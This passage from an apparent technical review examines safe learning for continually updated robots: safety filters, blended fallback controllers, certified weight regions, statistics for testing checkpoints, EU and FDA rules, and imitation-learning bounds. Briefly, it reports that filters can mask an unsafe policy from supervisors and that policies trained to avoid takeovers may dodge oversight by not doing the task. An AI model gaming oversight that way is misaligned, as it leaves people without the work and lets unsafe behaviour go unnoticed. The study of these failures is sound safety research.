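Suppose a cart balancing a pole is at 60% of its position limit and 50% of its tilt limit, which gives a margin of 0.39. If the cart moves to 80% of its position limit, the margin drops to 0.11. If the fallback controller takes over when the margin falls below a threshold of 0.2, it would already have done so. The threshold has to be above zero because the controller needs some room to recover.

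Fallback controllers are harder to design by hand for complicated robots. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that uses a learned estimate of safety to search for an acceptable action close to the requested one. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. This approach can handle robots that nobody can describe with a simple formula, but its protection is only as reliable as the learned estimate.

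### How a filter can hide an unsafe policy

Suppose the policy is learning by trial and error with the wall filter in place. At 10 centimetres from the wall, the filter reduces requests for 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 metres a second to 0.2. All three produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward to request 0.3 rather than 0.9. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Passing the learning signal back through the filter doesn't solve the problem, because a slightly different request still produces the same motion.

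The result can be an unsafe policy that looks safe. As long as the filter works, the gripper slows down near walls. If someone removes the filter or a distance sensor fails, the policy may drive the gripper into the wall at 0.9 metres a second. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) warn in *SAFEADAPT* that shields can mask the loss of safe behaviour this way. Over several updates, a policy could lose its learned tendency to slow down near people without any visible change in the robot's movements.

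Human corrections may not reveal this either, because the supervisor sees only the filtered motion and has no reason to correct it. A method that treats the supervisor's inaction as approval might then count the original request for 0.9 as approved. A system that trains by copying can avoid this by recording the action the robot carried out. Logging how often and how strongly the filter intervenes under each checkpoint is also useful, because a sudden rise would be an early sign of a new fault.

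Cao and colleagues showed how a hard switch to a fallback controller can stall learning. In their simulation, a policy had to balance a pole on a cart positioned at the centre of its track, or 0.1 or 0.2 metres from it, while the fallback controller kept the cart near the centre. For the two off-centre targets, the fallback controller's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps. The program's estimates of the value of actions also became unstable. The policy still chose actions that triggered the fallback controller, but learned little about avoiding them.

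### Blending the policy with a fallback controller

Cao and colleagues propose AutoSafe, which gradually mixes in the fallback controller as the safety margin shrinks:

action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × fallback action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, scaled from 1 well inside the safe region to 0 at its edge. The number p sets how late the fallback controller intervenes, and the system learns p along with the policy.

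With p = 3, λ is 0.18 when m is 0.5 and 0.53 when m is 0.2. If the fallback action is to stop, then at m = 0.2 a request for 0.5 metres a second becomes 0.24, and a request for 0.9 becomes 0.43. The two requests now have different results, so the policy can learn which is better. Blending also reduces the random variation that the policy uses to explore. When m reaches zero, the fallback controller takes over completely, because a mixture of a safe action and an unsafe one isn't necessarily safe.

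The following averages come from five runs per task. The scores use a different scale for each task, and higher is better:

| Simulated task | Score, hard switch | Score, AutoSafe | Violations, hard switch | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a drone to a target | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50 | 0 |
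| Guiding a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The advantage is clearest for the drone. The hard switch did slightly better at controlling glucose, and the difference for the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between runs. The team also trained a physical cart-pole system safely in three runs. The policy sent 50 commands a second while a separate computer updated its weights. AutoSafe still needs a good fallback controller, though, and designing one for a cart is much easier than for an arm that works around people.

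Oh and colleagues argue that hard filters don't have to reduce performance. They consider a perfect filter that changes an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. Such a filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best filtered policy must do at least as well as the best safe policy. It can't do better, because every filtered policy is itself safe.

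This result concerns the best performance training can eventually reach, so it doesn't contradict the stalled learning in the cart experiment. It assumes that the task and the robot's dynamics stay the same, that training starts in a safe state, and that the same filter stays in place after training. In simulated tests, the team observed no violations during training, and the filtered policies performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

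*Turning Safety into Competence* argues that keeping the same filter in training and use also lets the policy experience the consequences of being overridden and learn strategies that avoid it. For example, a gripper might take a slightly longer path that never requires slowing down for a wall. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through its filter, and it keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations. As the policy improves, it produces fewer new examples of danger, and without the old ones the filter's learned parts could lose their ability to recognize danger.

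### Limiting how far the model can change

Another option is to leave most of the model unchanged. Adaptive Residual Correction freezes the policy and adds small, bounded adjustments to it. If an adjustment causes trouble, switching it off restores the old policy at once.

The bound limits each action, even when the adjustment is only half trained, but small changes can add up. At 30 steps a second, an adjustment of 1 millimetre per step moves the gripper 3 centimetres in a second, which could be enough to move the spout past the rim of the mug. Gao and colleagues also note that adding learned corrections to a controller doesn't guarantee stability. If the adjustment responds to an old camera image, it may push the arm too far left and then too far right. Ruling this out requires a model of the robot and its controller as well as a bound on the adjustment.

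*Certificated Actor-Critic* changes the whole policy but restricts the direction of each update. It first trains a policy using a reward based on the barrier condition. It then trains the policy to reach a goal, using only updates that it estimates won't make the policy less safe. In a simulated cart-pole test, a policy trained with a short first stage was safe in 63 of 100 episodes before the second stage and in all 100 after it.

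The method assumes that safe policies have other safe policies close by. Formally, it assumes only that some nearby set of weights is safe, not that training will find it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues also point out that the program has to estimate the safe direction from data and that each update has a finite size. A step can therefore start in a safe direction and still end at an unsafe policy.

### Certifying a region of parameters

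SafeAdapt replaces that assumption with a proof. Anisimov and colleagues start with a policy that is safe on its original task and calculate how much its weights can change before it might choose an unsafe action. The method has three steps:

1. **List the critical situations.** An engineer supplies a rule that marks actions that could lead directly to harm. The program lists every situation with at least one such action, along with the safe actions available there.
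2. **Find a safe box of weights.** The program gives each weight a range around its present value and makes the ranges as wide as possible. For every listed situation, it checks that the policy would choose a safe action with any combination of weights in the box.
3. **Train inside the box.** Ordinary training proposes an update, and the program moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge.

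To check infinitely many combinations at once, the program calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, the result lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The program repeats this calculation through the network to find the lowest total probability that the policy could give to the safe actions. If a later update would raise this weight to 2.15, the program sets it to 2.1.

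If M actions are safe in a situation, their total probability must exceed M / (M + 1). For example, if three of four actions are safe, their total must exceed 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe action has less than 25%, so a robot that always takes the most probable action will choose a safe one. The test is stricter than necessary, so it may reject some safe weights, but it never accepts unsafe ones.

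The proof needs a finite list of situations and actions, at least one safe action in each situation, and a starting policy that passes the test. The robot must also choose the most probable action every time. Because the program corrects every update, the guarantee covers each version of the policy during training as well as the final one.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one layout, retrained it on another and then tested it again on the first. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. These are the averages over ten runs:

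| Training method | Safe choices in critical situations, old layout | Safe episodes, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After unrestricted training, only about one in eight critical choices was unsafe, but the player still ended up in a hole in nine out of ten episodes. Elastic weight consolidation helped, but a strong enough reward can outweigh its penalty. In a second game, where the player collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt again made no unsafe choices on the old layout and did as well as unrestricted training on the new one. On the largest Frozen Lake grid, eight squares by eight, SafeAdapt's performance on the new task dropped modestly.

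SafeAdapt preserves safety on the old task but not skill at it. In the apple game, its average score on the old layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted training. The proof also doesn't cover hazards that are new in the second task. A pouring robot certified this way might keep avoiding hands beside a mug but still bump into a child while learning to serve at a different table.

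SafeAdapt is far from ready for a physical arm. A four-by-four grid has 16 squares, while an arm with seven joints, each divided into 100 positions, has 100 trillion configurations, even without counting speeds or camera images. The calculated ranges also become less precise as they pass through more layers, so the safe box for a network with billions of weights might be too small to allow useful learning. Many robot policies generate actions from random numbers instead of picking the most probable one from a list. SafeAdapt's rule also covers only one step ahead, but an arm has momentum, so an action may make a collision unavoidable several steps before it happens.

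Anisimov and colleagues suggest using a shield to label actions that become dangerous several steps later, and using probabilistic guarantees where an exact proof is impractical. A nearer-term use might be a small network that chooses the pouring robot's next step. With five yes-or-no facts about the scene, the network would face only 32 situations, and the program could prove that no update would make it choose "tilt" with a hand beside the mug. A shield could also check every choice directly in so few situations, but with SafeAdapt the policy would remain safe even if the shield failed.

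## How can a revised model be tested before it takes control?

So far, programs can certify regions of weights only for very small problems, so for most robots, teams have to test a new checkpoint to find out whether it is fit for use. A team that has retrained the pouring robot to wait while a hand is beside the mug needs to test whether the new checkpoint waits and can still do everything the old one could.

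A revised model can be tested before release in four stages: replaying recorded cases, simulating, running the new model alongside the old one without giving it control, and allowing limited use. The early stages need few resources and endanger nobody, but only the last shows how the model handles a real pitcher.

### Replay, simulation and silent running

In a replay, a program feeds the new model the sensor readings from past episodes and compares its actions with the ones that worked. The recording of the hand beside the mug and every later correction become permanent test cases. A replay quickly catches a model that has lost an old skill outright or outputs actions in the wrong format. The team has to keep some recordings out of training, since a network may do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

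Recorded data cannot show where the new model's own actions would lead. Suppose the new model would grip the handle a centimetre lower than the old one did. The next recorded image still shows the pitcher hanging from the old grip, so the errors that would build up from the lower grip never appear. The new model can therefore choose nearly the right action at every recorded moment and still fail when it runs by itself. A good model can also score poorly in a replay, because a different action may work just as well as the recorded one.

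In simulation, the model's actions change what it senses next, so small errors can grow as they would on the robot. A computer can also simulate thousands of pours overnight. But water, cloth and contact are hard to simulate accurately, and a simulated person won't reach for a mug in all the ways a real one does. So passing in simulation mainly justifies moving the model to the next stage of testing, though failing is a good reason to hold it back.

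The new model can run silently, receiving live sensor readings and proposing actions while the old model controls the robot. This tests the new model under the current lighting and with the mugs in use, and shows whether it computes actions fast enough on the robot's own hardware. The team can also pass the proposed actions through the safety filter and count how often the filter would have changed them. However, the old model still determines which situations the robot reaches. If the two models disagree at the start of a pour, the team learns little from the rest of that pour about how the new model would have finished it.

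Limited use is the first stage in which the new model's actions have real consequences. The robot might start with cold water, at low speed, with nobody within reach and a supervisor ready to stop it. The team then lifts these restrictions one at a time. Each restriction makes the test safer but also less like the real job. An arm that pours cleanly at half speed may spill at full speed, so good results at one stage are only partial evidence that the model is ready for the next.

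### How many runs are enough?

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
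| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Many of the real-robot experiments above used about 20 attempts per task. A robot that spills one pour in seven would complete 20 in a row without a spill about one time in 20. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 pours without a failure, or about ten hours at two minutes each. If one pour fails, the total needed rises to 473.

A robot that updates its model frequently can't collect enough runs to show that any one version is reliable. If it replaces the model every five episodes, each version gets at most five runs, and even five successes are consistent with a failure rate of 45%. Gu and colleagues' TIDE issues a checkpoint after every five accepted episodes, but some of those episodes include takeovers, so they don't all count as successes by the policy alone. Pooling runs across versions doesn't solve the problem, because the newest version may be much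 worse than the average. A hundred successes spread over 20 versions suggest an average failure rate of at most about 3%, but a new version that fails four times in ten still has an 8% chance of succeeding in all five of its runs.

These limits assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Twenty pours into one mug in one spot are nearly the same test repeated 20 times, so they reveal little about pouring into a low bowl. Conditions can also shift for no obvious reason. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 324 simulated episodes eleven times with identical code. The highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points, whereas chance would have produced a difference of about 9 if the episodes were independent. They did not identify a cause for the extra variation.

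The limits also hold only if the team tests one model and accepts the result. If it tests 20 models that each fail 14% of the time, the chance that at least one passes a 20-run test is 64%. A team that keeps retraining until a model passes needs either a stricter test or a new test of the model that passed.

A release test should count injuries and near-accidents separately from failed pours. Even 299 pours without a burn would be weak evidence of safety, because the chance of a burn could still be nearly 1% per pour, or about one burn every ten days at ten pours a day. Few teams can run enough trials on every checkpoint to rule out rare harm, so protection against it has to come mostly from parts that stay the same across updates, such as a force limit or a fixed safety filter. Evidence about those parts can accumulate for months.

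### Accepting only a demonstrated improvement

Safe policy improvement accepts a new policy only when a lower confidence bound on its performance exceeds the performance of the old one. This is stricter than adopting whichever model does better in the test, because after a few runs the better score may be luck. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this rule to an automated driving system that learns, keeping the current policy unless the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

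*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead puts the bound on the difference between the two policies. In simplified form:

lower bound = (new − old) − 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one test to another, and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose the old model succeeds in 80% of its pours and the new one in 88%:

| Attempts with each model | Measured gain | Lower bound on the gain | Decision |
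|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | −0.5 points | Keep the old model |
| 200 | 8 points | +2.0 points | Adopt the new model |

The driving rule would reach a different decision after 100 attempts. By the same approximation, the new model's lower bound is 82.7%, which is above 80%, so the new model would pass. The rule treats the old model's score as exact, which is reasonable if that score comes from thousands of episodes, but not if both models have had only 100.

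With a 95% bound, a new model that is no better than the old one still passes up to 5% of the time. If a team tested one such model every week for a year, it could adopt two or three. The rule also protects only what the score measures, so the score has to count splashes as well as full mugs.

Under this rule, the robot keeps the old model by default. But the old pouring model tips water over hands, so the robot shouldn't pour near anyone's hand until a new model passes.

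Much of the research on safe policy improvement tries to avoid trial runs by estimating the new policy's performance from the old one's recordings. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes the usual approach, which gives each recorded episode a weight:

weight = (probability of its actions under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

Recorded episodes count for more if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce them. Each episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its actions, so small differences compound. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely to take each one, the weight is about 0.00003. A few recordings can therefore determine the whole estimate and make its confidence limits unreliable. If the old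 policy never removed a lid, no weighting can show what happens when the new one does.

In practice, these bounds can be too cautious to be useful. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compared its method with a confidence-bound method run at settings that gave only 10% confidence or none, presumably because stricter settings would have accepted almost nothing. In the paper's own method, the new policy follows the old one wherever there is too little data to judge a change. *Policy Learning with Abstention* similarly allows the new policy to abstain, in which case the old one decides. Both methods suit a correction that matters only in a few situations. They are harder to apply to camera images, because the program has to determine which images count as the same situation.

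### Is a correction better than a second try?

Robot policies often choose actions partly at random, so an attempt that failed might have succeeded on a second try. Sheng and colleagues designed a test that separates this luck from the effect of a correction. They used a frozen copy of π0.5, a vision-language-action policy from Physical Intelligence. When a monitor detected that the robot's arms had stalled, a small network took over for 40 steps and then returned control to π0.5. The network had learned from 116 rescues by a planning program, not from human corrections.

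Each simulated scene had a number that fixed its starting layout. For every scene, the team compared a run of the policy alone with a run that included the learned corrector. They also ran the policy alone a second time, as a control. With 324 scenes per task and three repeats of each, four tasks gave 3,888 pairs:

| Task | Success without the corrector | Change with the corrector | 95% interval for the change |
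|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 points | +9.4 to +17.7 |
| Rotating a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 points | −2.9 to +4.2 |
| Placing an object to the left of another | 38.3% | +2.3 points | −1.0 to +5.6 |
| Placing an object to the right of another | 34.0% | −0.8 points | −4.3 to +2.5 |

Only the hammer task shows a clear gain. There, the corrector turned 63.5% of failures into successes, which sounds impressive until one sees that a plain second run did so for 43.2% of them. The corrector also turned successes into failures. Sheng and colleagues combine the two effects in an identity:

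net change = ρ(1 − b) − βb

Here b is the policy's success rate without help, ρ is the share of failures that become successes, and β is the share of successes that become failures. For the hammer task, ρ is 63.5% and β is 29.1%, so the net change in success rate is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.135. For the second run, ρ is 43.2% and β is 36.8%, so the two terms cancel. A team that reports only the failures its correction fixed will therefore make the correction look much better than it is.

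A much simpler correction also helped on the hammer task. When a timer ran out, a script moved the arms back to where they had been 120 steps earlier and let the policy try again, which raised success by 15.3 points. The team found no difference between the script and the learned network, though the results weren't precise enough to show they are equivalent. Pausing the arms changed success by less than two points, so moving back seems to matter. Sheng and colleagues also calculate that a system that could notice a failed episode, reset the scene and start again would gain about 19.9 points, more than any correction they measured on all the hammer scenes.

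The results don't rule out useful learned corrections, because the corrector read only the arms' joint angles, not the scene, and all the tests used one policy in one simulator. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes another method for the same frozen policy, tested on all 50 tasks of the same benchmark. Average success rose from 65.4% to 73.1%, though about half of that gain disappeared when the uncorrected policy replanned more often. Sheng and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind lacked a repeat run. A repeat run matters when a study counts rescued episodes, but a difference in average success already includes the episodes that a correction spoils.

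For a release test, Sheng and colleagues recommend running a few hundred paired episodes, with a repeat run, before using any correction of this kind. Even a few hundred pairs may be too few. After 324 pairs, their check classified the QR code task as one where correction wouldn't help, but after 972 pairs the task was close to the break-even line. On a physical robot, a team can't recreate a scene from a random seed, so it would have to set up the same objects by hand each time. A retreat at the wrong moment could also hit something. In one of the placing tasks, the retreat script turned successes into failures more often than a plain second run did, by 12.6 points, although the interval ran from 0.8 to 24.2.

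### European rules for machines that learn after sale

A company that sells a learning robot also has to show regulators that later versions will be safe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to replace the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", the risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended learning, as well as those present on the day of sale.

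The control system of such a machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The control system must also prevent any change to its settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes during a learning phase. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. The version log for safety software uploaded after the sale must be kept for five years.

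Manufacturers also have to take account of the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Human gating fits badly with that principle if the robot is safe only while someone watches every pour and is ready to grab the controls.

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a robot after sale takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Under the European Union's definition, a change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain additional protective measures. Learning to remove lids, within limits that the manufacturer planned and assessed, would probably not qualify. Teaching a robot sold for packing boxes to pour boiling water might, and it could also take the robot outside its defined task.

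According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A safety filter that keeps learning would therefore need this assessment, but a pouring policy that learns behind a fixed filter may not, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep the policy separate from the filter.

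The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers continued learning. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that trains on its own actions could have this problem. Under Article 43, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

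In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, along with the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Article 43 isn't on that list, so when a learning robot needs a new assessment will presumably depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from a German workplace safety body, the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

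Until the new requirements arrive, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, but few exist. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

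They also worry about the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's 2026 text, software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for automation or better performance doesn't qualify. A provider could therefore describe a pouring policy as automation, even if people nearby depend on it having learned to wait for their hands to move.

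ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in one part and the finished application, including its tools and workplace, in another. It also includes guidance on contact between people and robots that used to be in a separate document. Limits on speed and contact force can stay the same whichever policy is running. But if a correction gives the robot a new task, the application has changed, and someone should review its risk assessment.

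### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for approving changes to medical devices before they happen, which could apply to surgical robots. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) replaced a version from December 2024. It recommends that a manufacturer submit a plan with three parts:

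- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance isn't legally binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria. The plan should also specify how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply to all devices or only some. For a surgical robot, the last detail distinguishes a policy that adapts to one hospital's surgeons from one that every hospital receives. According to JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change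 Control Plans*, the guidance covers both automatic updates and updates that people review. But MedTech Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device that adapts by itself, although it had authorised plans for some devices.

For the gallbladder robot developed by Kim and colleagues, a manufacturer might use such a plan to propose retraining the high-level policy on surgeons' corrections every few months, while leaving the low-level policy and the force limits unchanged. If the acceptance criterion were a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, each new version would need to complete 299 procedures in a row without a failure, compared with the eight procedures in the published test.

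## What can be proved about the whole loop?

Testing can't rule out rare failures in a robot whose model keeps changing, but a proof can cover untested situations if its assumptions hold for that robot. No existing theorem covers correction, retraining, supervision and safety mechanisms together. Each result below covers one part of the loop, and some stop applying as soon as the model changes.

### How errors add up over an episode

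Give each step of an episode a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which a policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert reaches. For a policy trained only on demonstrations of T steps, Ross and colleagues give this limit on the cost beyond the expert's own:

extra cost ≤ T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10, a tenth of the highest possible cost. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake in any one episode. In the worst case, the mistake comes at the first step and the robot never gets back to a situation it knows, so each of the 100 steps has a cost of 1. A 10% chance of a total cost of 100 gives an average of 10 per episode. Doubling the episode length quadruples the limit.

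DAgger has a different limit:

extra cost ≤ uTε + constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected during training, most of which the robot reached by itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover at a cost of one step, the first term is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The theorem doesn't give the size of the constant, so the gap between the two methods may be much smaller than the gap between 10 and 0.1. But the constant doesn't grow with T, and doubling the episode length only doubles the first term.

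The advantage disappears when mistakes can't be undone. If the robot drops the pitcher at the first step, even an expert can't pour from it, so u is about 100 and the first term is back to 10. The spills and collisions that matter most for safety often can't be undone.

The DAgger limit also applies to at least one policy in the training sequence, but not necessarily the last, so a team still has to test them to find a good one. The same limit holds on average for a policy picked at random from the sequence, but early policies can be much worse than the average. Over 300 rounds, an average extra cost of 0.3 would allow the first ten policies an extra cost of 9 each if the rest had none. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out someone being burned while the robot is learning.

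### What changes when people label only their takeovers

The DAgger proof requires the expert's action in the situations the robot reaches, including those where nothing looks wrong. It also requires a no-regret learner, whose average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property from a strongly convex training loss, which has a single lowest point, but neural networks generally don't have such a loss. The number of rounds required also grows roughly in proportion to u × T, whereas the HG-DAgger driving experiments used five rounds.

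Takeovers don't meet the condition on labels, because they leave the rest of the episode unlabelled. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *RLIF* that the DAgger bound still stays essentially the same, but this seems right only if the supervisor steps in at every wrong action. Suppose the robot acts wrongly in 5 of 100 situations and the supervisor notices 3. Training can remove every error in the labelled situations and leave the other two, which the takeover data would not reveal. The remaining error rate is 0.02, so the first term of the limit is 2 even with u = 1.

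The proof also compares the robot with one fixed expert, but the people who take over don't behave like one. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined about 40,000 takeover actions and found that the finished policies would have taken different, higher-valued actions in the same situations. Both the people and the policies succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers think the two had mostly settled on different ways of doing the task, such as approaching from the left or right. A supervisor who can't see the robot's whole plan may steer it from one workable plan to another.

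Even with perfect labelling, the bound only limits how much worse the robot is than its teacher, so a robot with a clumsy teacher can meet the bound and still be clumsy.

### Do corrections provably beat more demonstrations?

For years the two bounds were the standard theoretical argument for interactive teaching. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened that argument. The T² limit comes from counting wrong actions, but behavioural cloning can instead maximise the probability of the recorded actions, as many neural network policies do. Suppose the same network acts at every step, can represent the expert exactly, and learns from an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The shortfall in reward is then at most proportional to

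R × (complexity of the policy class) / (number of demonstrations)

where R is the highest total reward an episode can give. If the only reward is 1 for a full mug, the length of the episode drops out altogether. Foster and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can do better in general.

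This is hard to reconcile with experiments like those of Ai and colleagues, in which corrections helped far more than extra demonstrations. Three other results suggest where the advantage could come from.

**Counting individual labels.** Foster and colleagues count whole labelled episodes, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels. In their method, the expert labels just one moment in each episode. If such a label takes C times as much effort as one from an ordinary demonstration, interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R / u, which is about 33 when R = 100 and u = 3. On some of the four simulated tasks, the interactive method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. But a takeover gives many consecutive labels, which may take less effort than answering the same number of separate questions, and Li and Zhang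 leave that case to future work.

A program can exactly match an expert's choice between "left" and "right", but not a continuous quantity such as a speed of 4 centimetres a second. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the robot and the expert are both smooth and the robot naturally recovers from disturbances. For example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grew by 5% per step would reach about 13 millimetres after 100 steps.

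The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, and any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert closely will make one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly, Diffusion Policy did better, and running its actions in chunks helped further. Sending no commands beat every learned policy in the long run because the system settled by itself.

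The exponential result has exceptions that matter in practice. It doesn't apply if the demonstrations are varied enough, and more complex policies can avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that long enough action chunks keep a learned policy stable if the robot is stable when it runs commands without feedback. An arm with a good position controller may meet this condition, but a robot balancing a pole doesn't. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error. This is the strongest theoretical case for corrections, or for some other form of practice on the robot.

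Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, consider a learner whose model is too simple to represent everything the expert does. Suppose an expert carries the pitcher left or right of a vase for reasons the robot can't detect. The robot can't predict which side the expert will choose, but it can do equally well by learning that both sides are equally good. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner able to represent the value of the expert's actions can match the expert's performance if it can ask what the expert would do at points along its own path. They also prove that demonstrations alone aren't enough in general. In simulations, their method's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of questions the guarantee allows for grows with the fifth power of the episode's length.

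### Fewer takeovers, but is the task done?

Some methods train the robot to avoid takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why this may not teach it the task. In one of the paper's simulations, a supervisor stops a lunar lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these stops by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. RLIF, which learns only from the interventions, learned to stay up. A pouring robot could avoid every takeover by leaving the pitcher on the table.

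Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, also penalises differences from the policy the robot started with. In simplified form, it minimises

takeover rate + ω × (difference from the old policy)

where ω sets the strength of the penalty. The result can't have a higher takeover rate than the old policy. Suppose the supervisor intervenes at 5% of steps under the old policy. Its difference from itself is zero, so it scores 0.05. Any policy with more takeovers scores above 0.05, so it can't be the minimum.

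The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum and that the supervisor's chance of stepping in depends only on the situation and the action. It puts a bound on takeovers but doesn't guarantee task success, which depends on what the old policy had already learned. RIFT made almost no difference when the starting policy had learned only from takeovers and succeeded about half the time. With more useful starting policies, it consistently beat RLIF, even when the interventions came late. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

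### A warning learned from marked failures

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use human judgement to build an alarm. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any episode that becomes unsafe. The program records the situation at each stop and sets a threshold:

1. For each marked failure, find the distance to the nearest other marked failure.
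2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the distance at position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is now the share of failures the alarm may miss.
4. During use, raise an alarm whenever the robot comes within that distance of any marked failure.

Suppose the pouring robot's supervisor marks nine failures whose nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9 centimetres. For a miss rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth distance, 6 centimetres.

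If new failures arise in the same way as the marked ones, the chance that an unsafe episode produces no alarm is at most ε. This holds for any measure of distance and any pattern of failures, because the new failure is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A poor measure only causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduce these by also comparing the robot's situation with recordings of safe episodes.

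With N marked failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 / (N + 1). A 10% guarantee therefore needs at least nine marked failures, and a 1% guarantee needs at least 99. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of marked failures, so an alarm built from an unlucky set can have a miss rate above ε.

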